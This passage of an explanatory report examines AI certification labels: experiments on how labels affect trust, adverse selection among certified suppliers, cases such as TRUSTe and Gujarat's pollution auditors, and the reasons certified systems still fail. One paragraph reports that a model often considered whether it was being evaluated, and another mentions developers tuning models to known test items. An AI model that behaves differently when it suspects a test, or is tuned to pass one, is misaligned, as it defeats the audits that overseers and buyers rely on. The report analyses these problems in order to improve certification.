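Conversely, an assessor who tested reliability properly would reject some tools that pass explanation or fairness tests. Suppose a hiring tool gives applicants one point for each page of their CV. Anyone can understand it, and an explanation of its scores would be perfectly faithful, but there is no reason to think that long CVs come from good employees. A tool that drew applicants by lot would, on average, select every group at the same rate and have the same error rates in each, but it would shortlist unqualified people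 as often as qualified ones.

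## Do certification labels change what people believe and do?

People may read too much into a certificate, or they may ignore it. When researchers asked people to judge AI products with and without labels, the labels clearly raised trust in some experiments and made no difference in others.

### A seal on a breakfast guide

One experiment compared certification directly with explanation. According to *Explained or Certified?*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, 436 people used an AI guide that suggested breakfasts to suit their preferences and dietary restrictions. Each participant then saw an explanation of the system, an AI seal, both or neither, chosen at random, before answering questions about how well they understood the guide and how much they trusted it.

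People who saw an explanation scored 8.50 out of 11 on factual questions about the system, 0.62 more than those who saw neither. They also felt they understood the system better, but their trust did not rise significantly.

The seal changed neither perceived understanding (an average of 3.34 with the seal and 3.35 without it) nor trust (3.86 and 3.89). If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 109 people, so the true effect on trust could be up to about 0.2 points in either direction. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one.

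People who saw both the seal and the explanation did best on the factual questions, scoring 8.75 out of 11. OwnYourAI suggests that the seal may have drawn their attention to the explanation. That is possible, but they scored only a quarter of a point higher than people who saw the explanation alone, and the difference could be chance.

Unsurprisingly, the seal taught people nothing about the guide, since a seal contains no information about how a system works. It also had no effect on trust, which is more interesting because people usually expect a seal to raise trust. OwnYourAI points out that the seal was new and had no reputation, and that a bad breakfast suggestion does little harm.

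### What a seal is supposed to signal

The usual argument for seals comes from *signalling theory*, which economists developed for markets where the seller knows more than the buyer. The software company knows how good its CV tool is, but the recruitment firm doesn't. The firm can't rely on the company's claim that the tool is excellent, because a company with a terrible tool could say the same. A *signal* is an action that reveals the kind of seller to the buyer, and it works if sellers of poor products find it too expensive to copy.

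Suppose a certified CV tool earns its supplier £10,000 a year more than an uncertified one. A supplier with a sound tool spends £4,000 a year on certification. A supplier with a poor tool would have to rebuild it to pass, which would cost £15,000 a year. Only the first supplier will apply, so a buyer can infer from the certificate that the tool is sound. If $b$ is the benefit of the certificate and $c$ its cost to each kind of supplier, the condition is

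$$c_{\text{sound}} < b < c_{\text{poor}}$$

If the second supplier could pass by tidying up its documents at a cost of £6,000, both suppliers would apply and the certificate would no longer distinguish between them. A strict scheme is therefore more informative than an easy one, even if their badges look identical.

Tausch and colleagues argue that formal proofs should be the hardest signal to misuse because they take substantial resources to produce.

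But people also have to understand the signal. Tausch and colleagues describe research, from the early days of online shopping, into a seal called WebTrust that covered a shop's business and security practices. Customers who saw the seal expected better products, though it didn't cover product quality. The original researchers called this an *expectation gap*.

Experiments with AI labels mostly test the part of the theory about how people respond to a label. The researchers decide which products carry one, so suppliers don't have to earn it.

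### Experiments in which labels raised trust

The best-known positive result comes from a Swiss study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the Swiss population by age and gender. They used a real label, the Digital Trust Label, whose 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". The label comes from the Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation that also contributed 2,500 francs towards the survey.

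Each survey participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated their trust in each system and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100. Then they learned about the label and rated the same two systems again, this time as systems that had earned it:

| Average rating | Without label | With label | Change |
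|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.6 |

Willingness to use the system rose much more for hiring, from 36 to 64 (apparently medians), than for price comparison, where it rose from 75 to 80. Only 66 people had chosen the hiring scenario, so the exact size of that increase is uncertain.

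The method probably exaggerates the effect. Between the two ratings, participants were asked whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. The 71% who said yes may have raised their second rating to be consistent with that answer. No group rated the systems twice without hearing about a label, so it is unclear how much of the nine-point rise came from the label and how much from the questions.

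In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested graded labels instead of a simple pass. She showed 100 people in Germany and Austria fictional smart fridges and voice assistants. A quarter of the products had no label. The others had a red, yellow or green light showing how well the product met seven European Commission criteria for trustworthy AI. Half the products also came with an advertising slogan.

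Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose from red to green, and participants said they would pay more for a product with a better light. The slogans had no effect. The statistical evidence for the lights' effect is very strong, but the effect was to be expected, because participants had just learned that green meant high trustworthiness and had little other information besides a picture and an unfamiliar logo. The experiment shows that people can read such a label and are willing to use it when they know almost nothing else about the product.

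The lights had more influence on participants who said they knew a lot about AI, who rated green products higher and red ones lower than others did. Pfeuffer warns that this pattern may partly come from ratings bunching at the bottom of the scale. If the pattern holds up, labels would be least helpful to people who know little about AI, the group that needs them most.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (Almeida, Glaum and Scott, 2026) also concludes that certification labels increase the adoption of AI by raising trust.

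### An imaginary inheritance

Tausch and colleagues looked for an effect on behaviour as well as on trust. They asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. (The paper's abstract gives the sum as €10,000, but the instructions and the amounts people chose show that this is a slip.) One group got a robo-adviser with no information about its quality, a second got one certified by TÜV, a third got one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, and a fourth got a human adviser called Holger Müller.

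| | No information | Certified | Proved | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust. Trust was slightly lower with them, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

The paper's title asks whether verification might be "decisive for investment behavior", but the experiment was too small to settle whether a proof affects what people invest. The three robo-adviser groups did not differ significantly in the amounts they invested. The medians seem to support an effect, but people favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few people choosing a different round number can move the median by a lot. The averages are a better guide, and the gap between the first and third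 groups is about €4,300. Given how much individuals varied, the true difference could be anything from roughly €3,000 less to €12,000 more.

The proof's one clear effect was that people who got the verified adviser felt they better understood how it worked and what its limits were, averaging 3.30 out of 5 compared with 3.00 or just under for those who got no information. Tausch and colleagues welcome this as a clearer mental model, which seems generous because they measured only how well people thought they understood the adviser. Someone who has read that a computer checked the software may feel better informed without being able to predict anything it will do.

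In an earlier online study of AI seals that Tausch and colleagues cite, seals generally didn't affect trust either, but trust rose among participants who trusted the issuing institution. They also wanted mathematical verification more than any other kind of seal, although they understood it least.

Throughout the research, there is a gap between people's desire for labels and their response to them. In the Swiss survey, 81% preferred an AI with a label. In another survey that Tausch and colleagues cite, about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification or similar credentials very important. Asking people whether they want a label is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will influence them.

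### Why the results differ

The experiments vary in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Product | What each person saw | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OwnYourAI | Breakfast guide | One version, with or without a new seal | None found |
| Tausch and colleagues | Robo-adviser | One version, with or without a TÜV certificate or a proof | None found |
| Scharowski and colleagues | Six uses, from music to medicine | The same system before and after learning of its label | Up 7 to 9 points out of 100 |
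| Pfeuffer | Smart fridges and voice assistants | Products with red, yellow, green and no lights, mixed together | Higher from red to green |

One plausible explanation is that people have more reason to care about a certificate when a mistake could lose them a job than when it could only cause a minor inconvenience. In the Swiss survey, 63% wanted the label more for the high-stakes system, and 22% wanted it more for the low-stakes one.

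The earlier study of AI seals suggests that the issuer matters too, since an unfamiliar seal gives people no institution to trust. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label, 49% of answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company.

Starting levels of trust may also explain part of the pattern. Tausch and colleagues describe a theory, from research on web seals, that a seal helps a product people distrust but adds nothing once their trust passes a "tipping point". The Swiss results fit this theory, since the hiring system started at 36 and gained 28 points, while the price comparison started at 75 and gained 5. But a rating of 75 also has less room to rise, which would produce a similar pattern without a tipping point.

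None of these explanations fits the robo-adviser result well, because an inheritance is a serious matter, most Germans know TÜV from car inspections, and trust started near the middle of the scale. Tausch and colleagues suggest that people didn't take the stakes seriously because the money was imaginary. But the jobs and diagnoses in the Swiss survey were also imaginary, and the label still had an effect.

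In the robo-adviser experiment, the description of the certified adviser warned that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". This warning is accurate and unusually honest, and it may have cancelled out any trust the certificate created. If so, labels raise trust partly because people assume they cover more than they do.

Each person also saw only one adviser, whereas in both experiments in the table that found an effect, people could compare a labelled system with an unlabelled one. A comparison draws attention to the label and makes it easier to guess what the researchers hope to find. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, although nobody seems to have tested the same label with and without a comparison.

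Both designs resemble real situations. A director choosing between three CV tools sees their badges side by side, as Pfeuffer's participants did, and a badge may well sway her. An applicant sees only the tool that the employer has already chosen, so a badge on the application page will probably have less effect.

### Which certificate people prefer

People also distinguish between kinds of certificate if somebody explains the difference. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) compared certificates for the AI application itself, the process of developing it and the organisation's management system. People found certification of the application the most trustworthy for high-risk uses, while certification of the management system seemed to work best for low-risk uses.

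The first preference is sensible, since a management certificate is only weak evidence about a particular product. The second is harder to explain, but people judging a harmless product may care more about whether the company is respectable than about how well the product performs.

The certifier's criteria and the frequency of its checks had a moderate effect on how trustworthy people found the certification, while self-certification had almost no effect. This is reassuring only if people can recognise self-certification, which they can't do from the CE mark on a recruitment tool.

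According to OwnYourAI's summary of interviews with experts and lay people, both groups wanted certification of high-risk AI to be mandatory and specific to its context, with tests under real conditions, frequent checks and stronger government oversight. The experts added that a certifier of medical AI should assess how well the doctor and the system perform together. A diagnostic tool could pass every laboratory test and still make doctors perform worse if they rely on it when they shouldn't.

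The people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed also wanted to know who had written the criteria, how the audit worked and who had carried it out. Some criteria misled them. Eleven of the 12 said the definition of "security" matched what they had in mind, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction". Some worried about having too many labels, and one said shoppers already face about 20 for organic food.

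### When a product has no label

A label also affects how people see the products that lack one. Economists explain this with a theory called *unravelling*. Suppose four CV tools would score 90, 80, 70 and 60 on an honest test, and each supplier may publish its score or stay silent. If everyone stays silent, buyers assume the average, 75. The suppliers with 90 and 80 then gain by publishing. Buyers realise that the unpublished scores must now average 65, so the supplier with 70 publishes as well. Only the supplier with 60 stays silent, and buyers infer that its tool is the worst.

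The theory holds only if buyers become suspicious when a seller stays silent. But Pfeuffer's participants rated products with no light about the same as products with a yellow one. If buyers behave like this, the supplier with a score of 60 should say nothing and let them assume that its tool is average.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that voluntary disclosure is often incomplete in practice. For example, makers of healthier foods tended to use voluntary nutrition labels, while makers of less healthy foods often didn't. Compulsory labels made the unhealthy contents visible and changed what people bought. Restaurant hygiene grades had a similar effect and also led restaurants to improve. But public report cards led some healthcare providers to be choosier about their patients, which improves their figures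 but not their care.

Pfeuffer sees the middling ratings as a bias and calls for compulsory graded labels. The case for compulsion is good, since no supplier will volunteer to display a red light. It is less clear that the ratings are a bias, because the right rating depends on how many suppliers have applied for a label. Suppose there are 100 good and 100 poor CV tools, and the certifier passes 90% of the good ones it examines and 30% of the poor ones. If only 20 suppliers of each kind have applied, 82 good and 94 poor tools have no label. About 47% of unlabelled tools are then good, close to the 50% share among all tools, so a middling rating would be right. If all 200 had applied, only 10 good and 70 poor tools would lack a label, and a buyer should be very suspicious of them.

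Pfeuffer's participants had no way of knowing whether labels were rare. Few of the AI products that buyers see carry one. Scharowski and colleagues point out that, at least while labels are voluntary, a buyer can't tell whether an unlabelled system failed an audit or was never audited.

### More trust, or better-placed trust?

Most of these experiments measure whether a label raises trust, not whether it makes trust better calibrated. Pfeuffer deliberately used invented products to separate people's perceptions from a product's actual quality. The design suits that purpose, but an invented fridge has no actual quality to compare trust against, so there is no way to judge whether the green lights led anyone to a better decision. Ventura and colleagues make a similar complaint about research on explanations, where general ratings of trust often have no connection to how well the system performs.

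How much a label ought to raise trust depends on how selective the certifier is. If a share $p$ of all tools is good, and the certifier passes a share $g$ of the good ones and $q$ of the poor ones, the chance that a certified tool is good is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{label}) = \frac{p\,g}{p\,g + (1-p)\,q}$$

This assumes that good and poor suppliers are equally likely to apply. With the figures above, the label should raise a buyer's confidence from 50% to 75%. If the certifier passed 80% of the poor tools instead of 30%, the label should raise it only to 53%. Participants who rate a labelled system nine points higher might be too cautious in the first case and too trusting in the second.

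The Swiss hiring result looks worrying because people became far more willing to use a hiring system once it had the Digital Trust Label, which includes no measure of accuracy. The label covers other things, such as data protection and the continuity of the service. Some interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Adding such figures may not be enough, since one practitioner interviewed by Fischer and colleagues doubted that performance figures help people to trust a system.

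Testing calibration requires people to use systems of different quality. *Certified But Imperfect*, another summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes an experiment in which 644 participants used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. The researchers varied whether the system had a certificate and whether it was reliable.

Before people used the system, the certificate raised their trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and made them slightly less vigilant. After they had used it, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability mattered most. When the system was unreliable, the certificate also increased disappointment, which reduced trust further. Tausch and colleagues had expected a similar effect when they told participants that their investments had made or lost money. The outcome had a large effect on trust, but they found no clear sign that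 a loss reduced trust in the certified or verified adviser more than in the others.

A certificate seems to matter most at first and to lose influence soon after, as people gain experience with the tool. This is reassuring when the tool's mistakes are easy to see. But a recruitment firm gets little feedback on the applicants it rejects, so its first impression of a certified tool may last for years.

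OwnYourAI also reports that the certificate led to more appropriate reliance on the unreliable system, because people followed its correct advice more often. But appropriate reliance also includes rejecting wrong advice. If an AI is right in six cases out of ten, someone who follows it every time accepts all the correct advice and all four mistakes. To know whether the certificate helped, one would also need to know how often people rejected the wrong advice.

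Erlei and colleagues came closer to measuring whether people made good decisions. In their experiment, people worked through three kinds of task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Some of the systems were *lemons*, an economist's term for products with hidden defects. One version gave no information about the systems, and another showed each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, which determined how well it would perform on new cases. A third showed both accuracy and data quality, in a market with many lemons.

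Without information, people used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. Showing the accuracy helped them avoid lemons, and the benefit was large enough to offset a doubling of lemons in the market, though it shrank when lemons dominated. People chose better systems for the decisions they handed over, but did not hand over more decisions than before. A questionnaire about trust in AI could easily have missed this improvement, and some of the experiments that found no effect may have missed a similar one.

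Even when people could see both accuracy and data quality, they delegated only about 58% of the decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They did about 20% worse than if they had delegated every decision.

This experiment gave people a truthful figure about each system, which is more than most seals provide. Its results are therefore stronger evidence for labels that show how well a product performs than for badges that show only that somebody has checked it.

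## Why can a certified system still fail?

In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, a third of the lemons had a high and truthful accuracy figure but did much worse on new cases than in testing. A certified CV tool can fail in the same way, even if the certifier is competent and honest. It can also fail because the certifier had little reason to examine it closely.

### How many tests are enough?

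Suppose a certifier checks how often the CV tool misreads a file, for example by recording an employment gap that the applicant never had. She runs 500 CVs through it, compares the tool's records with the originals and finds no mistakes. Even so, a fault that affects one CV in 1,000 would go undetected in about 61% of tests this size.

If the tool misreads a share $p$ of all CVs, the chance that it reads $n$ independently chosen ones correctly is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the certifier can rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate she can't rule out satisfies

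$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Her 500 clean tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, or 60 misread CVs in every 10,000. To bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000, she needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, she needs about 4,700 in total to support the same claim.

Small groups require far more testing. Suppose 5% of applicants send CVs in a two-column layout. A random sample of 3,000 CVs contains only about 150 of these, and 150 clean results put the limit for this group at 2%, twenty times the limit for applicants as a whole. The certifier would have to test about 60,000 randomly sampled CVs to include 3,000 with two columns. She can avoid most of this testing by collecting two-column CVs on purpose, but only if she already suspects that the layout matters.

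The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If 3,000 applicants used the same university template, the tool will probably read all their CVs correctly or misread all of them, so the CVs count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. The certifier also has to recognise failures, which is easy when the tool misreads a date but hard when it rejects somebody who would have done the job well.

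### A different mix of applicants

A large test is less useful if the buyer's applicants differ from the people in it. Suppose the tool is right about 96% of applicants with conventional careers and 76% of career changers. The certifier tests it on a group in which 10% are career changers:

$$0.9 \times 96\% + 0.1 \times 76\% = 94\%$$

The recruitment firm specialises in helping people into new occupations, so half its applicants are career changers:

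$$0.5 \times 96\% + 0.5 \times 76\% = 86\%$$

The tool makes 14 mistakes per 100 applicants at the firm, compared with 6 per 100 in the test, even though the software is the same. If the pass mark was 90% accuracy, the certifier made no error in passing the tool, but it would have failed on the firm's own applicants.

The director can't do this calculation herself because the certificate gives only the 94%, not the accuracy for each group. Even with the separate figures, her result would be right only if the tool did as well on her career changers as on those in the test. If hers are mostly leaving the army and those in the test had mostly worked in shops, the 76% may not apply either.

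### What a proof covers

Formal verification avoids the problem of sample size because a solver considers every possible input. Tausch and colleagues give robustness to small changes in the input as the typical property to prove. For the CV tool, an engineer could write

$$\forall x':\ \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \ \rightarrow\ |f(x')-f(x)| \le \delta$$

Here $x$ is a CV, $x'$ is any CV that differs from it by no more than $\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ is the largest change in score that the engineer will accept. For example, a proof could guarantee that an applicant who enters 35 months of experience instead of 36 never loses more than 2 points.

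A tool that gave every applicant a score of 50 would satisfy the robustness formula. The proof covers only the property that the engineer wrote down, and a robust tool can still give wrong scores.

The investment software in the study by Tausch and colleagues raises the same difficulty. The full property has two parts: customers who dislike risk get a low-risk portfolio, and customers who want risk may get a riskier one. Without the second part, software that recommended the same savings account to everybody would pass. Somebody also has to define "low risk". If the definition uses price movements over the past ten years, the proof will still hold even if an investment that met the definition later collapses.

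Such a proof concerns only the model, so the system can still fail if a customer misunderstands a question or the surrounding program passes on the wrong answer. Tausch and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a system with such a proof "can be employed in real world safely". They acknowledge that verification takes a lot of computing. It suits narrow requirements that people can state exactly. Nobody can write a formula for "would do this job well", so the certifier still has to test for that.

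### When the model changes

The supplier may update the tool the day after the certifier finishes. Suppose the old version was right about 900 of 1,000 test applicants and the new one is right about 920. The update may have corrected 20 mistakes and introduced none, or it may have corrected 70 and introduced 50. In the second case, 50 people whom the old version judged correctly now get the wrong result. Accuracy is 92% either way, so a certifier who compares only the totals won't notice the difference.

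If every version is tested from scratch, a supplier with monthly updates would need 36,000 failure-free tests a year to keep supporting a claim of 1 failure in 1,000. The certifier could reuse the same 3,000 CVs each time, but the supplier's developers may then learn which CVs are in the test and adjust the model to suit them, which would raise its test score without necessarily making it better in actual use.

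Some models can also tell that they are in a test without help from their developers. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that a new model often considered whether somebody was evaluating it. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the calculation with $3/n$ no longer applies, because the tests don't represent ordinary use. A simple scoring model can't change its behaviour in this way, but a recruitment agent built on a large language model might.

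### What the auditor could examine

The value of a test also depends on what the supplier lets the auditor see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than *black-box* access, which only lets them submit inputs and look at outputs. *White-box* access also lets them examine the model's weights and internal calculations. *Outside-the-box* access covers surrounding information, such as training data, documentation and the supplier's own test results.

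White-box access makes the search for faults more efficient. An auditor who has the CV model's weights can calculate which small change to a CV would alter the score most and check whether that change should matter. An auditor with black-box access would have to try many changes and might never find the important one. Outside-the-box access could be even more useful for this tool, because the auditor could find out that the "hired" and "not hired" labels came from managers who rejected most women.

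Casper and colleagues think technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work on the company's premises, can keep the risk of leaks small. The later *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes graded levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. These levels would help the director more than the word "independent", because she could see how deep the audit went.

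### Who applies for a certificate?

All these problems can affect even an honest certifier who examines a fair selection of products. But the selection may not be fair, because suppliers decide whether to apply, and those with the worst products may be the keenest. Economists call this *adverse selection*. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) mentions the worry that bad drivers want more car insurance than good ones.

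Take again a market with 100 good and 100 poor CV tools, and a certifier who passes 90% of the good tools she examines and 30% of the poor ones. When good and poor suppliers are equally likely to apply, 75% of the certified tools are good. Now suppose that only 20 of the good suppliers apply, because the rest have satisfied customers to recommend them, while all 100 poor suppliers apply:

| | Good tools | Poor tools | Share that are good |
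|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 18 | 30 | 38% |
| Not certified | 82 | 70 | 54% |

A buyer would now do better to choose a tool without the certificate, although the certifier is exactly as strict as before. Edelman derives the general condition. A certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if

$$P(\text{certified} \mid \text{good}) > P(\text{certified} \mid \text{poor})$$

In this market the figures are 18% and 30%. The certifier would have to pass fewer than 18 of the 100 poor tools to make her certificate informative again.

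### Privacy seals on websites

Edelman tested whether something like this had happened to the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. He compared about half a million popular sites, using membership lists from two issuers, TRUSTe and the Better Business Bureau's BBBOnLine. He relied on SiteAdvisor for data on how the sites actually behaved. The company's software signed up to each site with a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and looked for spyware.

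| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when he controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which give operators more ways to misbehave.

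Some of the 50 sites may have followed all of TRUSTe's rules, which set no limit on how much email a site could send. Edelman argues that ordinary users treat such a seal as a general sign of good conduct, so he measured what they care about. That seems reasonable, but it means the study is partly about users misunderstanding the seal, not only about lax checks. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

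When a study with the same conclusion appeared in 2006, TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous, since 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. These figures don't really answer the criticism, because certified sites can still be worse than average if enough bad sites apply, and a site can rewrite its privacy policy without sending less junk mail.

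BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and Edelman presents its seal as a modest success. The evidence is thin because it rests on three bad sites out of 287, so few that the true share could easily be as high as the 2.5% among other sites. BBBOnLine's strictness also made it slow. It had a backlog, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe's members seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 in January 2006. He had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the comparison in the table.

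### Why buyers don't catch on

Edelman suggests that companies keep paying for misleading seals because some users are slow to learn to ignore them, or never learn. A company can test a seal by showing it to a random half of its visitors and comparing sales, so those that keep renewing probably find that it increases sales.

The AI market experiment supports the idea that people learn slowly. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions and found out after every one whether the answer was right. Those who had no information about the systems barely improved at estimating how many were lemons.

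The experiment also helps to explain why the same label can be useful in one market and harmful in another. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15% of the time. All the good systems and a third of the lemons had a high accuracy figure, which gives these odds for somebody who picks a system with a high figure:

| Lemons among ten systems | Systems with a high figure | Share of these that are good | Chance of a right answer |
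|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 88% | 81% |
| 6 | 6 | 67% | 65% |
| 9 | 4 | 25% | 34% |

Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. With nine lemons, participants would therefore have done better to ignore even the systems with high figures. The results roughly follow this pattern. Seeing the figures helped people get about 1.2 more answers right out of ten when there were three lemons and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

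The experiment used fixed prices, so it couldn't test whether good suppliers leave the market, which is the most damaging effect the theory predicts. Suppose a good CV tool is worth £10,000 a year to a firm and a poor one £2,000. If half the tools are good and buyers can't tell which, a buyer will pay at most £6,000. A supplier whose good tool costs £7,000 a year to provide then has to leave the market. The share of poor tools rises, buyers offer even less, and more good suppliers leave.

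### Who pays the certifier?

Edelman points out that a certifier paid by the website owners it certifies earns a fee only if it approves them. TRUSTe, for example, charged website owners up to $7,999 a year. By his account, it had received 3,416 complaints about its members since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. He cites a report that it revoked only two certificates in ten years.

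In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The FTC had accused TRUSTe of telling the public that it recertified companies every year, when it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also accused TRUSTe of letting clients keep describing it as a non-profit organisation after it became a commercial company in 2008.

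TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed check. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies. The missed checks don't prove that any of those companies mistreated customers' data. But for up to seven years, people who looked at the seals couldn't tell which companies TRUSTe had checked that year.

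### Accusations against a compliance company

Similar questions arose in 2026 about Delve, whose software helps companies obtain two common kinds of evidence about information security: SOC 2 reports, which accountants write about a company's controls, and certificates for the management standard ISO 27001. In *Delve*, an anonymous writer, deepdelver (2026), accused the company of faking evidence, writing conclusions for auditors who rubber-stamped them, and skipping major requirements.

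Delve denies this. According to TechInformed, the company says independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and customers may bring their own. The Tech (2026) reports that Delve's founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. Delve also offered customers free repeat audits and independent security tests.

LiteLLM, whose software connects developers to more than 100 AI models, was one company caught up in the dispute. It advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and TechInformed cites a report that Delve had handled the work. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM's software that collected passwords and other credentials. These versions were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM traced the attack to another supplier's security scanner, which attackers had already compromised.

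A company with flawless security management can still install a scanner that somebody else has tampered with, so the attack doesn't prove that the certificates were worthless. But LiteLLM found weaknesses of its own that made the damage worse, including permanent passwords for publishing software and a scanner that it hadn't locked to a known version. A thorough auditor might have caught these. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists the changes the company then made, such as separating the steps of its release process. The company also decided to seek new certificates with independent auditors.

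IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a bad certificate may be legally liable. The recruitment firm could therefore be responsible for applicants' stolen data even though its software supplier had shown it a certificate.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from factories. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat, India, have had to submit a yearly emissions audit from an auditor they choose and pay themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. Under the existing system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 for a typical textile plant. Some auditors probably made up readings without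 taking any.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system, and the others, chosen at random, got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditors' pay came from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
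- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, and 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met it. Such false reports were 80% less common under the new system. The difference also appeared when researchers compared the same auditors under both systems, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones doesn't explain it.

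The plants also responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

Because the four changes were made together, the experiment can't establish how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. AI auditing differs in at least one important way, because auditors may disagree about which applicants a CV tool should have shortlisted, whereas two laboratories can compare measurements of the same chimney. But AI auditing has much the same conflict of interest. A software company that pays for a certificate can usually pick the certifier, and the AI companies that promised outside audits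 under the White House accord will hire the auditors themselves.

### What would make certificates more reliable?

Random assignment would stop suppliers from seeking out a lenient certifier, and central payment would ensure that certifiers lost no income by failing a product. For CV tools, a public body could collect a fee from every supplier and assign each tool to a certifier at random. This would probably need a law, because suppliers have little reason to give up their choice of certifier. The AI Act currently lets the provider choose, even where a notified body has to take part. There would also have to be enough certifiers with the right expertise, since an expert in face recognition may know little about recruitment.

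An honest audit often costs more than a dishonest one. In Gujarat, the new fee was almost twice what plants had been paying. A scheme that offers cheap, fast certificates should therefore make a buyer suspicious.

Re-checks are easier to introduce. If somebody repeats a random share $q$ of all audits, a certifier who falsifies $k$ of them faces at least one re-check with probability

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

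If 20% of reports are re-checked, as in Gujarat, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten false reports will be re-checked. AI is in some ways well suited to re-checking, because a second laboratory can run the same tests on the same version of a model if the supplier keeps a copy. Re-checking deters false reports only if they have consequences for the certifier.

Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for negligence, so that users could claim damages if a certifier's failure to take reasonable care harmed them. TRUSTe's terms instead prohibited users from relying on its certifications at all. Liable certifiers would charge more, however, and might turn away risky products, which need checking most. Edelman also suggests the milder measure of making certifiers publish the complaints they receive about certified companies.

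Accreditation already exists as a remedy for AI, but it is still rare in places. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand had accredited only four certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 by September 2026. Accreditation can keep out incompetent certifiers, but it doesn't change who pays them. In Gujarat, nearly three in ten audits were false even though the auditors needed the regulator's approval. They had to renew that approval every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for false reports.

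## Can a certificate replace technical inspection for a non-expert deployer?

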